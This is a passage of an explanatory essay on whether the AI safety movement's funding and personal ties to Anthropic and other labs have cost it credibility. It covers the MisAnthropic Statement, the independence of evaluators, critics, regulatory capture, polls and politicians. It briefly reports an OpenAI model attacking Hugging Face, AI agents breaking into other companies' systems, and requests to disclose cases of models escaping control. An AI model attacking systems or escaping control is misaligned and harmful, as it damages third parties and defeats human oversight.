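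The statement's language is harsh, but its demands are weaker than the 2023 letter's. Its signers want people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but they propose no law, pause or limit on training. Aguirre went further in his own comments, saying that Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and press for a law that makes its competitors do the same. Verdon probably would not have signed a statement that included those demands.

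### Who did not join?

The first list had nobody from METR, Redwood Research, Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project or Coefficient Giving. Hinton, Bengio and Tallinn were also missing. Some of them may have been among the hundreds who signed over the next week. Those who didn't sign don't seem to have said why in public, so it would be wrong to treat their absence as a defence of Anthropic.

METR has an obvious reason to stay out, whatever it thinks of the company, because an evaluator that had publicly declared Anthropic unsafe would find it hard to present its next review as impartial. METR had also agreed a month earlier that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low. Others may have disagreed with the statement. Someone can want every lab to slow down and still think it unwise to single out the one that has most clearly asked for a slowdown.

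Financial and personal ties could also explain some of the silence, particularly among people whose donors, spouses or former colleagues have a stake in Anthropic. But the Center for AI Safety led the campaign even though it had received money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors had invested in Anthropic. The executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy had also funded, signed too.

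Parts of the field can therefore oppose a lab that many people in the field helped to build. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Elmore's group and others had been saying so for years, but the larger and better-connected organisations had not.

The delay had a partly innocent explanation, since Anthropic did not drop its promise to pause until February 2026 and did not describe its plans for self-improvement to public investors until late October. But safety advocates knew from the beginning that it intended to compete at the frontier, and they had much more influence over it then. In 2021 Anthropic needed Tallinn's money and recruits from the safety field, but by the week of the statement it could rely on its customers and the stock market.

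## Has the link cost AI safety its credibility, and with whom?

Safety advocates lost most of their leverage over Anthropic as it grew, but they are still associated with the labs. An official who hears an advocate warn that AI may kill everyone can find out in a few minutes that the advocate's donor, spouse or former employer owns shares in a lab, and then has to decide how much of the warning to believe.

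### What is an interested warning worth?

To work this out with Bayes' rule, the official needs to judge how much more likely the speaker is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose the official starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the speaker is four times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the official multiplies the odds by four and gets 1, a 50% chance. If the speaker would give nearly the same warning either way, like the chief executive in the earlier example about forecasts, the multiplier might be only 1.2, and the chance rises to 23%.

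A speaker's financial interest can make a warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives the official no reason to go below 20%. Going lower would make sense only if people gave such warnings more often when there was no danger.

Silence from the same speaker would be more informative. If the speaker warns 96% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, the ratio of the two rates is still 1.2, but silence should lower the official's estimate of the probability of danger to about 5%.

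Ties among the speakers can damage their credibility more than money can. Five trustworthy people who had studied the question separately, each with a ratio of four, would raise the official's estimate from 20% to 99.6%. If four of them had adopted the fifth's view, the five warnings would count as only one, and the estimate should stop at 50%. Real experts on AI risk fall somewhere between these two cases. Many of them read the same forums and took grants from the same funder, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to fear AI after decades of building it.

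### The evaluators' shared past

In a recent open letter about evaluators who work inside frontier labs, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, asked the labs to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined who ran the member organisations and found the same names recurring. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, had been a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. Page Hedley, the head of Guidelight, had advised OpenAI, directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs one of the main expert panels on AGI timelines. Bak-Coleman wrote that, with a few exceptions, these groups belong to a network that grew with effective altruist funding.

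Shared employers are a good reason to doubt that the twelve groups' judgements are independent. The judgements could still be right, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. Bak-Coleman also calls the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity a "crank" claim, so he might distrust the evaluators whatever their history. But his evidence should worry people who fear extinction even more, because they have the most to lose if an evaluator is lenient. Of all the complaints about AI safety, this one depends most directly on the field's ties to the labs and their funders.

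Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially. It has also looked outside the safety field for evaluators, to the consulting firm Accenture and to Hugging Face, the company that an OpenAI model attacked in July. Its talks with Hugging Face were at an early stage in October. Accenture has no roots in effective altruism, but it isn't independent of Anthropic, because the two companies have a large commercial partnership.

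### Critics who want attention on present harms

In October 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that fears about AI's distant future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. OpenAI was ten months old and Anthropic did not exist, so the labs' fundraising can't have caused the complaint.

Calo, a law professor, drew a second argument from the labs' later success. Writing in Undark in 2023, he said that most signers of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction were probably sincere, and that some were his friends. But he thought the statement also suited the industry, because a company can respond to a hypothetical catastrophe with workshops and white papers, while fixing biased software or replacing lost jobs would cost it a lot. He argued that people can't simply worry about both, because money and attention are limited and the statement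 itself described preventing extinction as a "priority".

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics until 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, object to the ideas shared by people building AGI and people worried about it. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and connect these to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that those who promise utopia and those who predict extinction belong to one tradition. An idea's origins are poor evidence of whether it is true. Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of these origins, that nobody can fully test a system meant to do everything, because engineers test a product against the tasks it is meant to do.

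The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes the most direct case against the shared expectation. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so large and vague that it takes priority over everything else. Eric Schmidt, for example, has said that people are not organised to solve climate change, and some in the industry conclude that more data centres are worth the pollution because AGI may solve the problem. AI Now also thinks talk of AGI changes who counts as an expert. Nurses know how AI affects patients and parents know how it affects their children's schools, but both groups have less say if the main question is when a machine will surpass everyone.

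AI Now argues that people who warn of extinction help the industry they fear, by making AI look all-powerful and feeding an arms race with China. Its case rests partly on the work of scholars who thought that large models could only remix what people had already made. That view is out of date now that AI has produced original proofs in mathematics. AI Now's argument about corporate power is no weaker, because power concentrated in a few companies is more worrying when their systems are very capable.

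Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in comments on the institute's website that Anthropic has, since its first safety policy, paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and to steal data from the Mexican government. She thinks Anthropic is now dropping a "veneer of safety" because it no longer helps the business.

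AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, compares the labs with tobacco companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that cigarette executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. In his view, AI companies are doing something new by exaggerating future dangers to make current ones look small, and then presenting themselves as the only people who can control the technology. He points out that even the nuclear industry, which really could cause catastrophes, has always played them down.

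He is right that policy changed. A 2016 White House report discussed superintelligent machines but concluded that they should have little influence on current policy. By 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was quoting a warning about extinction. His evidence that companies planned this is weaker. He cites the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Elon Musk signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. He also says that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months after her speech, but the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in November 2025, more than two years later, and its main reasons were cost and competitiveness.

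### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

The forum essay *AGI Hype* explains why companies might want lawmakers to concentrate on AGI. If lawmakers write rules for AGI and it never arrives, companies can sell ordinary AI with few restrictions, whereas rules for ordinary AI would limit some of their freedom immediately. The argument works only if writing one set of rules keeps lawmakers from writing the other.

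Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

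Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. The adjusted P-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
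|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

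The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. If anything, people in the first study became more worried about immediate harms too. Participants in every group of the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One contrary result came from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third study. But half of the second study's participants were British and all of the third's were American, so the effect could still exist among British people.

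The experiments also can't show what years of such headlines do, because each participant read five of them once. More importantly, a survey respondent can rate two dangers highly, but a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions, where the questions are who sets the agenda, who gets the funding and who counts as an expert.

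Laws provide a little mixed evidence about AI safety's credibility with institutions. The AI Act covers the use of AI in hiring and policing as well as severe risks from the largest models. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risks, and two weeks later signed a law to protect children who use AI companions. Neither case shows what legislators would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

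### Critics who doubt that AGI is near

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would probably doubt AGI forecasts even if no forecaster had money at stake, though the labs' interest in hype supports their case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argue that nothing dramatic has to happen when a system meets some definition of AGI, because companies will still need years to find uses for it and reorganise around them. They object to estimates of extinction risk mainly because there are no past cases to check them against.

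Cal Newport, by contrast, distrusts the labs because he finds their sincerity alarming. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. Yet the more he talked to people connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, the more he believed that they meant what they said. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will take less care about the damage they do on the way, and he blames this attitude for the attack on Hugging Face. He compares OpenAI's experiment to putting a fleet of untested self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one of them wins a navigation contest.

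Newport therefore wants the government to intervene, although he expects "cyber mayhem" rather than extinction. Advocates defend the labs as sincere, but if Newport is right, that sincerity makes the labs more dangerous.

One of Newport's readers objected that models had gone from about 2% on a hard reasoning test to solving it completely within 2026, which hardly suggests that many breakthroughs are missing. Another replied that such tests are narrow. OpenAI published its agents' solution to a Millennium Prize problem the same month Newport wrote. That leaves fewer abilities he can describe as out of reach for AI, though it doesn't refute his view of superintelligence.

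Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, compares attending a conference on AGI to attending a service for somebody else's religion. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) writes that these gatherings are "not full of cynics and frauds" but of well-meaning experts. He objects to their language because describing a faulty program as scheming or deceptive makes it sound more capable than it is, which may lead a hospital or court to trust it too much. He also describes sceptics apologising for their scepticism before they speak.

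Salvaggio thinks the existential-risk movement has persuaded lawmakers and journalists far better than its critics have. Because he considers this unfortunate, his view is fairly credible evidence that the movement's ties had not ruined its credibility with those audiences by late 2025.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, made this charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed Bruce Yandle's distinction between "Baptists", who sincerely believe a regulation is needed, and "bootleggers", who profit from it. Andreessen's bootleggers were chief executives who wanted rules that would keep out smaller rivals. He added that anyone who is paid a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too,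 which would include most of the safety field.

By the same standard, Andreessen's own arguments deserve some scepticism. In 2025 his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Brockman's support also suggests that not all lab leaders want to be regulated.

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and still advises President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. In July 2026, addressing the company's criticism of Chinese open models, which American start-ups use and adapt, he said on *All-In* that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

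When Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called in September for the industry to slow down, Sacks told them to go ahead. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks argued the two companies lead the field, so they could prevent superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. He rejected what he said they wanted in return, which was an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace their liability for harmful products. He also questioned METR's independence.

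The capture charge is easier to check than a charge of insincerity, because people can see who pays for a rule. A safety law that cost each developer $10 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $50 million, but only 0.015% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. Such a law would help Anthropic. But the charge is weak for SB 53, which Anthropic supported, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, for which the same cost would be at most 2% of revenue.

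The charge of self-interest is stronger against an antitrust waiver. If the leading labs agree to train smaller models, each saves money on chips and worries less about being overtaken by the others, much like members of a cartel. The agreement could still prevent a disaster. A government could reduce the risk of collusion by limiting the waiver to training and safety, excluding prices and customers, and letting outsiders read the agreements.

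Liability, which Sacks prefers, works well for damage that a company can pay for. The EU will treat software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. But a company worth $1.5 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most 15% of it, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

Andreessen and Sacks generally favour light regulation of technology, so they would probably oppose most AI safety laws whoever proposed them. Anthropic's ties to the safety movement gave them a useful argument that also appeals to people who dislike large companies. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". Yet after Jacob Coxon resigned, Sacks took Coxon's claims seriously enough to use them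 against Anthropic, saying that its share sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated them, according to DMNews.

### What does the public believe?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies but share many of their stated fears. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Because those two shares add up to 147%, at least 47% must have held both views.

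That is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust of the labs has led people to dismiss the danger. People may have other reasons to believe in it, including the summer's reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. When asked to choose, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

| Poll | Date | Finding |
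|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | September 2025 | 72% want independent experts to test AI, and 80% want safety rules even if development slows |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 59% lack confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, and 67% in the government to regulate it |
| Gallup | 2026 | 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 |
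| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% think AI is developing too fast, and 39% trust neither party to handle it |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 86% want companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slows |

The first row comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, and the Pew figures come from The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses was even lower in 2023 and 2024. If distrust came mainly from labs issuing warnings while raising money, trust should have fallen steadily over those years as they did more of both. But Gallup asked about businesses in general, most of which use AI without building it.

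Political affiliation now affects how people answer polls about AI. Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats' views have since become much worse and Republicans' better, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a similar change in confidence that the government can regulate AI, probably due more to who is in the White House than to anything a safety group did. The parties are closer on the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans hold that view.

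None of these polls asked about safety organisations. The nearest evidence is a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that asked Americans whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. Researchers at universities and non-profits were among the most trusted, along with international bodies and independent technology journalists. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, so it had an interest in that answer. The question also didn't mention who funds non-profit researchers. A better survey would tell half of its respondents that a group's donors own shares in a lab, then compare how much each half trusts the group.

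### How have politicians used the link?

Senator Bernie Sanders distrusts the labs' leaders but relies on their warnings. Walker (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that he said humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". After Coxon resigned, Sanders argued that "the very people building this technology" admitted how dangerous it was.

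On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

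Republican Senator Bernie Moreno drew the opposite conclusion from the same warnings. On 5 October he wrote to Amodei that he could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while telling them its product might kill them. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and wanted him to say more about how AI could defend the country.

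Sanders and Moreno disagree about whether a lab benefits from hiding its product's dangers or from publicizing them. If a company normally hides them, as tobacco firms did, a warning from its own staff is an admission and therefore strong evidence of danger. The same warning is almost no evidence if the company gains from looking powerful. Frontier labs have both interests, so politicians can cite whichever one supports the bill or letter they already have in mind.

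Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Anthropic about its finances as well as safety on 27 October, a day after it filed its S-1. According to the Chinese report *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026), she asked whether the company's safeguards matched its models' abilities, how going public would affect the risks, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment in it. The same day, three House Democrats separately asked five AI companies to disclose every known case of a model escaping control, and to report new ones within 48 hours. Warren set a deadline of 3 November, and the share sale went ahead 16 days after that deadline.

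The Trump administration has been less consistent than Sacks's remarks suggest. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But his administration later told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and obtained the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If METR's ties disqualify it, as Sacks implied, the administration will have to find equally skilled evaluators without such ties.

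### What do safety advocates reply, and who now works with them?

Advocates often answer that critics misread their motives. A reader of Calo's article suggested that people who warn of extinction want to convince others because they believe the warning themselves. The reader added that stopping AI development would also prevent many of the present harms that Calo accused them of hiding. The second argument helps only advocates who want a pause, because the present harms would continue if the labs kept building carefully.

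A commenter on *AGI Hype* who believes AGI is imminent raised a harder problem, which is that policymakers and funders seem to hear that AGI is coming but ignore the conclusion that people should stop building it. If only people who draw the wrong conclusion benefit from the forecast, an honest advocate can't fix that by keeping quiet about the forecast. The commenter asked whether the author's policies would change if AGI were near. The author replied that they should, but that governments should rely on a wide range of researchers for forecasts, not on Altman.

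Advocates can also point out that they criticise the labs. Some signed the MisAnthropic Statement, and Mowshowitz, who fears AI as much as almost anyone, calls Anthropic "deeply disappointing" at times. Such criticism makes an advocate's warnings more informative, because someone who depends on the labs has something to lose by criticising them. It is weaker evidence about advocates who have stayed silent.

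*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, gives a philosophical reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It argues that when the possible harm is enormous, even a low probability deserves attention. An official whose estimate of the risk rises only from 20% to 23% after a warning from someone with a stake in the matter should still want somebody to investigate, since 20% was already far too high to ignore.

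Some critics and advocates have begun to cooperate without settling these arguments. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group outside the effective altruist network, belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum alongside METR. Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, attended the same conference on AI in September 2026.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points of agreement with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides thought that nobody had solved alignment, that people should not hand critical decisions to AI systems soon, that governments needed more expertise, and that companies should be more transparent. They still disagreed about whether AI would transform the world within a few years. But a law requiring labs to report dangerous incidents would be useful whether or not it did, so both sides could support one without trusting the labs'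 forecasts.
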